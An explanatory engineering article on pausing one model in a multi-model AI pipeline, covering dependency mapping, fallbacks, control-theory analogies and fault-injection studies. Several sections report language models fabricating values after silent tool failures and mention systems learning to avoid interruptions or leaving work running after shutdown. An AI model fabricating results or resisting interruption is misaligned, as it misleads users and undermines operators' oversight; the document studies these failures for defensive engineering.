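# Safely pausing one component of a multi-model AI pipeline

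## What it means to pause one model in a pipeline

A multi-model pipeline is a system in which the outputs of some AI models become the inputs of others. When a customer types a question, for example, one model may sort it, another look up documents, another write the answer and another check it. Operators sometimes have to take one of these models out of service temporarily, for example because it is producing bad answers, its supplier has found a security flaw in it, or a government has intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how government intervention took two Claude models offline in June 2026. The rest of the pipeline keeps running, on software designed on the assumption that the missing model would be there.

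Engineers have several names for multi-model AI systems. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses "compound AI system" for a system that tackles a task with multiple interacting components, and treats "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" as overlapping terms. "Pipeline" can refer to all of them, whether the models run in sequence, branch or feed back in a loop.

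A component is one model, or one agent built on a model, that does a defined job inside the larger system. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and choose the next action from the result. Components that supply another's inputs are upstream of it, and those that use its outputs are downstream. Where one component ends depends partly on how much of the system the observer can see. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees a single component, while someone with internal access sees a model, filters on its output, queues for human review and a layer of customer settings. An operator who switches off "the moderation model" may therefore accidentally stop the review queue as well.

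### Three common shapes

The simplest pipeline is a chain. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, a generator (usually a large language model) writes an answer from those passages, and a checker compares the answer with the passages before it goes out. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that every answer also depends on the document collection, the policy for what to fetch, and the embedding model. The embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings, and the retriever cannot search without it.

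A router picks one of several models for each request, often to save money. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes QARouter, a question-answering system in which a small classifier estimates how hard each question is and sends it to either a local model or a paid commercial one. The system matched the single-model baseline at 27 percent lower cost. The best number of passages to retrieve shifted with the router's threshold, so the designers could not tune the two separately. Pausing the router may therefore require changing the retrieval setting.

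OpenAI's GPT-5 launched in August 2025 as a family of models behind a router (Fortune, 2025). The router broke for part of a day. Users still got answers, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the product "seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Routers can also be used for safety. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that went offline in June 2026, ran behind classifiers that diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who pauses such a router has to decide which model will handle all the requests in the meantime.

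An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns them to specialised agents and assembles the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the specialised agents generally do not see the whole task. They also distinguish agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. An engineer who pauses a model in a workflow can read from the code what happens when that step is missing. An orchestrator chooses its next step at run time, so it may keep retrying the paused agent or give its work to an unsuitable one.

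Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand includes a hypothetical case of this kind. A small flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents repeatedly replan and pass subtasks around until the system runs short of resources. Partial failures then lead to invented outputs, which downstream agents accept as true.

Real systems combine the shapes. The test pipeline in *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has a router, a retriever, a reranker (which puts the retrieved passages in order of relevance), a generator, a tool executor and an orchestrator. From 150 incident reports, Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components, where health checks on each separate part detect nothing.

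### An invented example: a shop's refund pipeline

Consider a shop that handles refund requests with a pipeline. The shop is invented, and so are all its figures.

A router reads each customer's message and passes refund requests on. A retriever fetches the order and the refund rules that apply. A fraud scorer scores the request from 0 to 1, where a higher score means fraud is more likely. Requests with high scores wait for a member of staff, and the rest go straight to the decision model, a language model that approves or refuses them. A policy checker tests each decision against the shop's rules, and a payment tool, which is an ordinary program, sends the money.

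| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Refund requests | 1,000 an hour |
| Fraudulent requests | 40 an hour, at 60 dollars each |
| Requests the fraud scorer flags for staff | 60 an hour, of which 30 are fraud |
| Staff capacity | 80 reviews an hour; staff catch every fraud they see |
| Handling time, unflagged requests (940 an hour) | 90 seconds each |
| Waiting time, flagged requests | two hours on average |
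| Approvals by the decision model | 90 percent of requests |

Half of the scorer's flags are false alarms, and it misses 10 of the 40 frauds each hour. Fraudsters try to steal $2,400 an hour, and the flags stop $1,800 of that. Staff could review 20 more requests an hour. About 120 flagged requests are waiting at any moment, because 60 arrive each hour and wait two hours on average.

### What "switching off" can mean

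Suppose the fraud scorer starts flagging honest customers and the manager wants it switched off. Engineers could take that instruction in four ways.

Pausing the scorer means stopping it temporarily and keeping its state (its settings, memory and unfinished work) so that it can resume. Isolating it means cutting its connections so that it can't act on or serve the other components. An isolated scorer can still run. For example, it could score copies of old requests while engineers study its mistakes.

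Rolling a model back means replacing it with an earlier version. The decision model still receives scores, but a 0.7 from the old version may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from the new one. Shutting a model down means ending its running processes and preventing them from restarting. When a supplier retires a model, the shutdown is permanent and affects every customer still calling the model on the same day. The workflow-automation platform Make warned in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

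Ending a component's process can leave its work running. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs on without it. A program may even start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu is writing about test environments for AI, but the same things could happen outside them.

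Perez similarly argues, from a legal perspective, that stopping a machine is seldom a single act of switching it off. Operators can revoke a system's identity and authorisations altogether, or remove only some of its permissions or tools. Perez also compares connected systems to a railway, where halting one train affects the others on the network.

### How one absence harms the other components

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage on November 18, 2025 that shows several kinds of harm at once (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Nobody had planned a pause, but one model lost its input, which puts the components downstream in much the same position. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score every request for signs that a bot sent it. The model reads a file listing the traits to look for, normally about 60.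 A database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

On Cloudflare's newer traffic software, visitors got error pages. Missing input like this is at least easy to notice, but it is harder to foresee, as a shorter Cloudflare outage on December 5 showed. Engineers had turned off an internal testing tool that, as far as they knew, had no effect on customer traffic. The code skipped the tool correctly, but a later line tried to read the tool's result, which didn't exist, and failed. According to Cloudflare (2025), the errors lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic it serves.

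On November 18, Cloudflare's older software showed no error but gave every request a bot score of zero. This misleading input would have caused customers with rules to block bots to turn away large numbers of real visitors. A zero from the shop's fraud scorer would instead make every request look honest, and the 30 frauds an hour that staff now catch would go straight to the decision model. A silent failure is output that passes every technical check but is wrong, and Paul and Nandy found this pattern in about half of their incidents. Language models add to the problem because they tend to accept their input as correct. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units.

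Pausing a component can also leave work half done. If the shop stops its payment tool after the money has gone out but before the tool has recorded the payment, a restart may pay the customer twice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that runs an agent and its tools, says a stop has to settle the tools still running, the open requests for human approval and the helper agents. In one fault it records, a stop closed an approval request that nobody had refused, but the model later received the message "denied, do not retry" about that request.

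Overload happens when work piles up or moves elsewhere. In 8 of the 10 timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy studied, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 percent within minutes, because the orchestrator held requests open while it waited. A circuit breaker prevents this waiting. It is a software switch that stops calls to a failing component and immediately returns a prepared answer. People can be overloaded too. If the shop replaced its scorer by sending every request to staff, 1,000 an hour would reach a team that can review 80. Restoring a component can also cause overload. After Cloudflare restored the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard. Engineers use the term "cascading failure" when a fault or absence in one component causes failures in others, which then cause more.

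Some components protect the rest, and their absence can go unnoticed because everything else keeps running, sometimes faster. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of data on the reputation of IP addresses, and mail kept arriving with less accurate spam detection. A system fails open if it lets everything through when a check is missing, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. The shop has to choose between the two for its fraud scorer and its policy checker.

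The slowest harm to appear comes from learning from distorted data. If the shop retrains its scorer on staff verdicts, a week without flags produces no verdicts, so the training data will miss any new fraud scheme from that week. Other components may also adjust. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which keep adapting to one another can suddenly lose a stable pattern of working together. Perez cites a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that a system trained on rewards can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them.

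### The order of work

A good pause has five steps: prepare, decide, stop, watch and restart. Preparation starts long before anyone wants a pause. It produces a dependency map, which records what uses the component's outputs, state, capacity or protection and what each user assumes about them. It also produces a substitute, often called a fallback, which downstream components receive in place of the missing output. Together, the map and the substitute give the pipeline a chance of graceful degradation, in which it keeps running with reduced but known and acceptable function.

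Before pausing a component, operators decide how far to stop it and who may give the order. They then usually drain it, letting it finish the work it has begun but giving it no new work, until it reaches a safe stopping point. At that point, removing it leaves no task in an inconsistent state. Operators then mainly watch the downstream components, where any damage would appear.

Lu's account of coordinated shutdown gives reasons for this order. Before stopping an agent, operators must disable any task that will start when the agent's regular signal stops. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. After the stop, an independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access rights. A restart requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the component will use again. When unsafe activity calls for an immediate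 stop, Lu would have the verifier work afterwards to avoid delaying it, and the operators then have only the map and the substitute they prepared beforehand.

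## How linked AI models differ from a networked control system

Long before anyone linked language models together, engineers had worked out how well a system can run when some of its messages are lost. A networked control system keeps a physical quantity, such as a drone's position or a furnace's temperature, close to a target. Sensors measure the quantity, a controller calculates a correction, and actuators (motors, valves, heaters) apply it. These parts communicate over a network that sometimes loses messages. Mesquita and Hespanha model such a system as a loop with two unreliable links, one from the sensor to the controller and one from the controller to the actuator. A message that arrives too late to use counts as lost.

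A pipeline with one component paused resembles a networked control system in which one link has stopped delivering. Some of the mathematics for such systems applies to the pipeline, but most of it rests on conditions that language models don't meet. If all of it applied, an operator could calculate in advance how long a pause could safely last.

### How many messages a control loop can lose

The simplest case has a single number, x, which is the distance from the target. At each step k it follows the rule

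x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

where u is the correction and a is the factor by which the distance changes if there is no correction. With a = 1.2, the distance grows by 20 percent a step. The controller measures x(k) and sends u(k) = −a·x(k), which brings the distance to zero in one step. The message arrives with probability p, whatever happened to earlier messages. If the network loses it, the actuator does nothing, so u(k) = 0.

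Because x can be positive or negative, engineers track its mean square, M, which is the average of x² over many runs. The next x is zero with probability p and a·x with probability 1 − p, so on average x² changes by a factor of (1 − p)·a². Real systems also suffer a small random disturbance at every step. If q is the mean square of that disturbance, then

M(k+1) = (1 − p)·a²·M(k) + q

When (1 − p)·a² is below 1, the effect of each disturbance fades and M settles at q / (1 − (1 − p)·a²). When it is 1 or more, their effects add up without limit. The mean square therefore stays bounded if p is greater than 1 − 1/a². For a = 1.2 the threshold is 0.31, so the loop can lose up to 69 percent of its messages.

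| Share of messages that arrive | Long-run mean square, as a multiple of q |
| --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 1.0 |
| 70 percent | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | 3.6 |
| 35 percent | 15.6 |
| 31 percent | 156 |
| 30 percent | grows without limit |

As the table shows, "bounded" is a weak guarantee near the threshold. A loop that receives 31 percent of its messages is technically stable but probably useless.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, found the same threshold for the other link, from the sensor to the controller. A Kalman filter is a standard algorithm that estimates a system's state by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. The researchers proved that the expected estimation error stays bounded when measurements arrive above a critical rate, and can grow without limit below it. For a system described by a single number, the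 critical rate is exactly 1 − 1/a², where a is the growth factor. For a system with many quantities, the same expression, using the largest growth factor, gives only a lower bound. The change at the threshold is abrupt. In one of their simulations, raising the arrival rate from just below the threshold to just above it cut the estimation error by about three orders of magnitude.

All of this assumes that the network loses messages at random and independently. During a pause, every message is lost, so p is zero. With a = 1.2 and no corrections, the distance grows about sixfold in ten steps (1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2). The equation can still provide a deadline. A system that can tolerate a doubling of the distance has three steps, because after the fourth the distance is 2.07 times what it was. If a is below 1, the distance shrinks by itself and there is no deadline.

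### Holding the last input or sending zero

An actuator that receives no message can apply zero, as above, or hold, which means repeating the last input it received. Schenato (2009) compared the two in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* and found that neither is always better, even for a system whose state is a single number. The argument for holding is that the right correction now is probably close to the right one a moment ago.

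With a = 1.2, either strategy can keep the loop stable only if the network loses less than 69.4 percent of the messages. Schenato compared the two by giving each its own best controller and adding up the squared distances over time, starting from a distance of 1. When large corrections are not penalized, applying zero always gives the lower total. At a loss rate of one half, Schenato's formulas give a total of about 3.6 for applying zero and 8.2 for holding. Holding does badly when several messages in a row are lost, because the actuator keeps pushing after the distance has gone and overshoots. The best controller for holding therefore sends smaller corrections, 0.375 times the distance compared with 1.2 times for applying zero.

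Holding the last correction works better than applying zero when corrections are heavily penalized and losses are rare. The best corrections are then small and change slowly, so the last one is a good guess at the next. As the loss rate approaches the limit, applying zero becomes better again.

A controller that stops for good produces the longest possible run of losses. Suppose it sends −1.2 to cancel a distance of 1, then stops. If the actuator applies zero from then on, the distance stays at zero until something disturbs it. If the actuator keeps applying −1.2, the distance reaches −1.2 after one more step and about −31 after ten.

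Schenato also mentions a more elaborate method, in which each message includes several planned future corrections for the actuator to use if later messages fail to arrive. Pipeline operators have similar options when choosing a substitute for a paused component, and one default is unlikely to suit every operator.

### What carries over

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys attempts to put language models into control loops and matches the models' flaws to familiar network faults. It treats a slow reply as a delay, and a failed or timed-out call as a lost message, after which the system keeps its last setting. It treats a plausible wrong answer as a disturbance, because the system receives and uses it.

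Linked AI models most resemble a networked control system when the language model only occasionally adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, such as its target or its limits, and the controller does the fast work. Du and Chan argue that if the controller would be stable with ideal settings, and the model's errors have a known limit, the whole system stays within bounds that widen with the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. They present this as a template for designers, and each design would need its own proof. The guarantee weakens as the model takes more direct control. Engineers can check model-written control code offline before using it, so the classical guarantees survive, but almost none remain when the model issues the commands itself.

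The same reasoning helps in judging whether a pause is safe. If the shop had a model that proposed changes to its refund rules once a month, the shop could pause that model for a week and keep using the current rules. But the decision model handles every request as it comes, so there is no stable layer beneath it to keep handling requests during a pause.

### A gap that does not look like a gap

In a control loop, the receiver can detect which messages are missing. The Kalman filter that Sinopoli and colleagues studied uses a record of which measurements arrived. When one is missing, their derivation substitutes a dummy measurement with infinite noise, so the filter gives it no weight and relies on its prediction alone. A language model has no such rule and may fill the gap with plausible text, leaving downstream components with a message that looks complete.

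Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They built 1,024 test questions, each asking for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model could obtain only by calling a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. It either reported an error or reported "ok" and returned something empty, garbled, out of date or blacked out. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value without warning that it was unreliable, or declined to answer and gave a false reason.

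On the 688 questions in the main analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a Google model from 2025) gave dishonest answers 14.1 percent of the time under an ordinary business prompt. Almost all of the variation came from whether the tool reported the failure. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3 percent when it reported "ok" and replaced the value with the marker "redacted". Three other models also fabricated more often under the business prompt than under a neutral one, and the smaller models had higher rates.

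With one added instruction, the researchers told the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and the dishonest share fell to 0.87 percent. The line turns missing data that would go unnoticed back into a known loss, which control theory takes as its starting point. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they audited includes instructions for tool failures in its standard prompt.

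*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0 percent of cases and admitted failure in 82.2 percent. Most of the agents that fabricated had never retried. But when the tool refused access outright, agents still fabricated in 11 to 15 percent of runs. An explicit signal helps a great deal, but an operator shouldn't count on the zero rate that Sethi and colleagues observed.

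### Text has no fixed scale

A control message is a number with a known meaning. If the measurement is 5 percent too high, the correction is 5 percent too large, and an input of zero means no push. Engineers use this proportion between error and effect to prove that small faults stay small. Du and Chan point out that language models lack this proportion. If the shop's policy checker receives "Refund this order only if the customer returns it" without the last six words, the instruction is still valid but has a different meaning. Zero isn't neutral either, as with the shop's fraud scores.

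In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how faulty messages affect teams of agents. They used 100 tasks from five settings, including an online shop, a discussion forum and software repair, with three language models and three team layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker and checks the evidence itself. The flat layout adds a link to the sequential one, sending the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.

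The researchers ran every combination three times without faults and three times under each of six faults, including losing a message, delivering only part of it, altering its content and replaying an old one. A fault took effect in 15,882 of the 18,900 runs, and the task failed in 80.2 percent of those 15,882.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when part of the message was missing and 26.3 percent when its content was altered. No failures were silent when the worker's evidence never arrived or arrived too late, so a completely missing message was far easier to notice than an incomplete one. In one run, three required fields of evidence were missing, and the verifier accepted the rest. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because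 the evidence no longer supported it, so the recorded failures include some correct answers.

The damage from a given fault depended heavily on the task. In the flat layout, altered content caused 99.6 percent of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1 percent of software-repair tasks. Partial messages caused 53.0 percent of shopping tasks and all software-repair tasks to fail. An operator could not have ranked these faults by severity without knowing how each task used the messages.

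The layout of the team mattered more than the choice of model. Under faults, flat teams completed 53.0 percent of tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones. In matched runs, switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

As in a networked control system, a spare path helps only if it carries information the fault has not affected. When the fault hit the evidence on its way from the worker, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others if the message was lost, and about 42 points more often if its content was altered. When the fault hit an earlier message, their advantage was below one point. A later message can also make up for a lost one, as it does in a control loop. In one group of 110 runs on website administration tasks, the fault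 destroyed an observation, but the worker could look at the page again. It received a later observation in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later observation failed.

These results are less encouraging for someone planning a pause. If an operator pauses the worker itself, neither path has any evidence to carry, which resembles the earlier faults where the flat layout gained almost nothing. The spare path also did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of runs in the sequential layout and 16.6 percent in the flat one.

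### There is no equation for the system

The critical arrival rate depends on *a*, and nobody can give a value for *a* in the shop's case. If the shop paused its fraud scorer, how fast losses grew would depend on how soon fraudsters noticed and how the decision model treated requests without a score. Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for language models in control loops. Even their template assumes a limit on the model's errors, and someone would have to establish that limit for each system.

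Without an equation, operators have to learn what a missing part does by removing or damaging it on purpose. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. They placed a program between the agents and the tools to falsify, delay or block the replies. To get a realistic mixture of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects. In that mixture, 91 percent of the faults were permanent, meaning they affected every later call once they began, and the most common fault by far was a plain error message.

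The experiment combined 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, two language models and three repetitions. Each combination ran without the program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. That made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another language model scored the tasks, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Yet the smaller model still completed 95.6 percent of its runs under faults, and the larger one 91.1 percent. A dashboard that counted completed runs would have shown a slight dip while the quality of the work fell by 60 percent. That figure is an average across tasks. Scores fell by 19 percent on a unit-conversion task, which a model can do from memory, but by 97 percent on one that needed live data about video games.

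This is probably the closest published experiment to a badly prepared pause, because a tool that returns the same error on every call behaves much like one switched off without a substitute. It provides little evidence about occasional losses. Scores did not fall further as the number of faults in a run rose, but most runs had a single permanent fault from the first call onwards, so the researchers could hardly have detected an effect of the loss rate.

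OpenAI's gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the version with 20 billion. Given the statistical uncertainty, the larger model could still have a modest advantage or disadvantage, and neither model is close to the best available in late 2026. Still, Zhou and colleagues, working with different models, also found that changing the model rescued few runs. On present evidence, an operator has no reason to expect a stronger downstream model to make up for a missing component.

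### Connections change, and receivers adapt

A control engineer usually knows which parts send messages to which, whereas agents choose which tools to call as they work. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, agents that received a faulty reply next called a different tool in 57 percent of cases, retried the same tool in 21 percent, and answered without calling any more tools in 22 percent. The framework around the model affected these choices. In one framework, agents switched tools after 68 percent of faults, while in the other two they most often stopped calling tools.

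If the shop's decision model were an agent that could choose its own sources, it might take the order details from the customer's message while the retriever was paused, and some of those messages come from fraudsters.

Receivers in a control loop can also adapt. The Kalman filter, for example, changes the weight it gives to each measurement, but by a formula that engineers can analyse. In the reasoning traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. One agent faced a permanent fault but spent four rounds of planning on the theory that its requests were in the wrong format. Another gave up on its tool and answered a question about AI conferences from memory, scoring 9.4 out of 10 because the subject was well known.

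In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on open problems in the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) describe how many agents acting at once, each on its own goals and observations, change the conditions for one another. Some of the resulting behaviour appears only in live operation and is hard to reverse. For example, an agent that has stored a note that order lookups are unavailable may keep avoiding the retriever after the shop restarts it.

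## Finding out what depends on the component

No equation predicts how a pipeline behaves when a component is missing, so an operator has to find out not only which programs use the component but also what each one needs from it. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same fault could ruin nearly every shopping task but hardly any software repairs, because the tasks used the message differently.

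Engineers can build a dependency map in three passes. In the declared pass, they read the registries, configuration files and code that describe the system. In the observed pass, they watch which programs exchange calls and messages. In the tested pass, they remove or corrupt the component in a copy of the system and see what changes. Each pass generally takes more work than the one before, and each can find dependencies that the others miss.

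### Undeclared consumers and correction cascades

In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google describe how a model can acquire users its owners don't know about. A model often writes its predictions to a file or a log, and other teams build on them, often under deadline pressure and without telling the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues call the resulting systems undeclared consumers. The owners can no longer change the model safely because they don't know what a change will break, and pausing the model for a day is a bigger change than most.

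A correction cascade is a chain of models in which each one adjusts the output of the model before it. Suppose the shop's finance team wants to predict which customers won't pay what they owe, and trains a small credit-limit model to correct the fraud score rather than start from scratch. If fraud scores run 0.2 too high for people who return a lot of shoes, the credit-limit model learns to subtract 0.2 for them. When engineers later fix the scorer, the credit-limit model still subtracts 0.2 and now underrates those customers' risk. If the scorer stops and a program fills the gap with zeros, those customers get a meaningless risk of minus 0.2. Sculley and colleagues warn that a long enough cascade can reach a deadlock, where improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

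Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) extended the list of such problems in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewing 60 studies and sorting 31 types of debt into seven classes. They treat undeclared consumers as a threat to safety and trust, whereas Sculley and colleagues wrote mostly about the cost of maintenance.

AI agents have also made it easier to create undeclared consumers. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a company gives an agent the job of approving purchases and reviews its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents start to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. A map the company drew at launch would not include those agents.

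### What a user can depend on

Dependencies on data are the easiest to see. The shop's decision model needs the order record that the retriever fetches, and needs it in the expected format. Paul and Nandy attributed 5.3 percent of their 150 incidents to type errors at the boundary between components, such as text arriving where the next program requires a number.

Components can also depend on stored state, meaning anything one component saves and another reads later. If two agents share a memory of past conversations, one can affect the other without sending it a message. Pausing the agent that writes to the memory leaves the other reading notes that are no longer updated.

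Timing and capacity matter when a component controls how much work reaches the others. For example, a router that sends easy questions to a small model keeps the large model from being overloaded. The shop's fraud scorer similarly limits how many requests reach staff, who receive 60 an hour and can review 80.

Statistical assumptions are harder to spot because they often amount to a single number in a settings file. The shop flags 6 percent of requests, so someone has chosen a threshold that about 6 percent of this scorer's results exceed. A replacement scorer might rank customers just as well but give slightly higher scores. If 10 percent of its scores crossed the same threshold, staff would receive 100 requests an hour, 20 more than they can handle. Sculley and colleagues recommend that a prediction include information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used.

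Some models depend on a component for training data. A model can influence which examples it later learns from, as the shop's scorer does by choosing which requests staff examine. Sculley and colleagues also describe hidden feedback loops, where two systems affect each other through the outside world. In their example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. A change to either one alters what visitors click on, and so the data the other learns from. Pausing one could change the other's behaviour weeks later, even though the two have no direct connection.

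Finally, a component may protect others that never read its output. The shop's payment tool takes no input from the fraud scorer, but the scorer's flags stop 30 frauds an hour from reaching it.

### The declared pass

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's parts. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of such an inventory for an AI system. The list has seven groups of entries, which cover topics including models, datasets and infrastructure. One entry describes how data flows between the system's parts, from source to destination, including calls to outside services. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a web page from the French cybersecurity agency, presents the inventory as a map of components and their dependencies.

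The G7 format records that one piece of software includes another or derives from it, so it mainly shows what a system is made of. To pause a component safely, engineers also need to know which systems use it, so they have to collect the bills of materials of every other system and look for the component in each.

Engineers also need to know which names to search for. A program may call a model by an alias, such as "latest", which the supplier can point at a new version at any time. Engineers who search the configuration only for the exact version they plan to pause will miss every program that uses the alias. Two parts of a pipeline can also use different names for the same model from a supplier, and both will stop if that model does. The G7 list helps because it separates a model's name from its identifier, its version and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files. If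 the producer gives no version, the inventory should mark it as unknown, and the operator should investigate that entry before a pause.

Automatic routing also hides dependencies. The configuration names a router, which picks a model for each request, so the map has to list every model the router can pick. For example, an application whose settings named only Claude Fable 5 also depended on the classifiers in front of it and on the weaker model that handled diverted requests.

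Engineers can supplement these documents by reading the code, and software can do much of the reading. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a program's agents, prompts, models, tools, shared memory and approval rules, and the links between them. The paper compares it with three existing inventory tools on 100 agent programs. One of those tools listed 3,615 entries but no links between them. AgentFlow analysed 98 of the programs and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links.

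Language models can also map the dependencies from a code repository. In *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), experts reviewed the graphs that several models produced from the same code. All of the graphs contained the core dependencies, and about 10 percent of the links in the weakest one were spurious. That is probably good enough for a first draft, since a spurious link takes an engineer some time to check, while a missing one can cause an outage.

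AgentFlow includes every path that the code permits, because the code doesn't show whether an agent will use a given tool. It covers only programs built on five common agent frameworks, and excludes finished agent products and agents that people assemble without writing code. The biggest gap is programs outside the repository. If the finance team's credit-limit model reads the scorer's log, the scorer's code contains no sign of it.

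### The observed pass

A trace records what a system did while handling one request. Tracing software divides it into spans, one for each operation, such as a model call or a message between agents. Engineers can collect traces over time, along with records of who opened which files, to see who used the component's output.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents and regularly comparing the official registry of agents with those running. Any running agent that isn't in the registry is missing from the declared map of dependencies. The agencies would also refuse access to unregistered agents, and Sculley and colleagues likewise suggested restricting access. An undeclared consumer then gets an error when the operator chooses to tighten access, and its owner comes forward before the pause.

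Logs show the order of events, but not what each step relied on. Two neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and a file from the start of a task may not be used until the end. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these dependencies after a run. It records a firm link when a later call contains an exact identifier, filename or web address from an earlier result, and a possible link when the two share only a value or a term. A language model can then propose changes, and the software rejects any that break the order of events. Wu and colleagues have labelled the true dependencies in only 10 runs, with 234 links in all, so the method's accuracy is not yet known.

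*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) sorts links between steps into those observed in the trace, those declared through added logging, and those inferred from an assumption. An observed link proves only that two steps touched the same resource, not that one relies on the other. Suppose an agent reads a price, reserves a room and then confirms the booking. The confirmation is valid only while the price is current, but the trace shows only three successful steps.

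To test how informative the observed links are, Zhao used them to predict which agent runs would fail. On three of six collections of runs, the links improved on a simple prediction from the run's length and size. Zhao then rewired the maps of these links so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real maps did not predict failure clearly better than the rewired ones on any collection. The test was narrow, and rewiring could not change two of the four measures Zhao took from each map. Still, an operator should treat the links in a trace as leads to check in the tested pass.

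Observation also misses anything that doesn't happen during the observation period. One day of records has a one-in-seven chance of including a weekly job, so the period should cover the longest cycle in the business. Some code runs only in rare conditions. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Tools may also run outside the area an operator monitors, and a safeguard leaves little trace when it has nothing to block.

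### The tested pass

Engineers have long tested machine learning models by removing one input at a time. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly to find inputs a model could lose without harm. Such tests usually train a new model without the input, so it can learn to use the others instead. During a pause, the existing model loses an input it was trained to use, so the damage may be much greater. A test for a pause should therefore leave the downstream models unchanged.

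Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of test with tracing in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. Their tool wraps around an existing system, so engineers need to change little of the existing code. They demonstrate the tool on a small team in which a planner agent writes a plan and sends it to a coder agent.

1. Engineers mark a few boundaries in the program, such as the start of a task, each agent's step, each message and each model call. The tool then records a span whenever the program crosses one. For a message, the span includes the sender, the receiver and a fingerprint of the content.
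2. They run a task without any fault to get a baseline trace. In the example, it contains two model calls with one message between them.
3. They write a rule that says where a fault should occur and what it should be. The tool can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a model call time out, or report that a tool isn't installed. Dropping all of an agent's messages comes closest to pausing it.
4. They run the same task again with the rule switched on. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace, with a label describing the fault, so that engineers can line up the two runs.
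5. They compare the traces to see whether the effect stayed local, spread to later steps or made the whole task fail. The tool doesn't automate this comparison.

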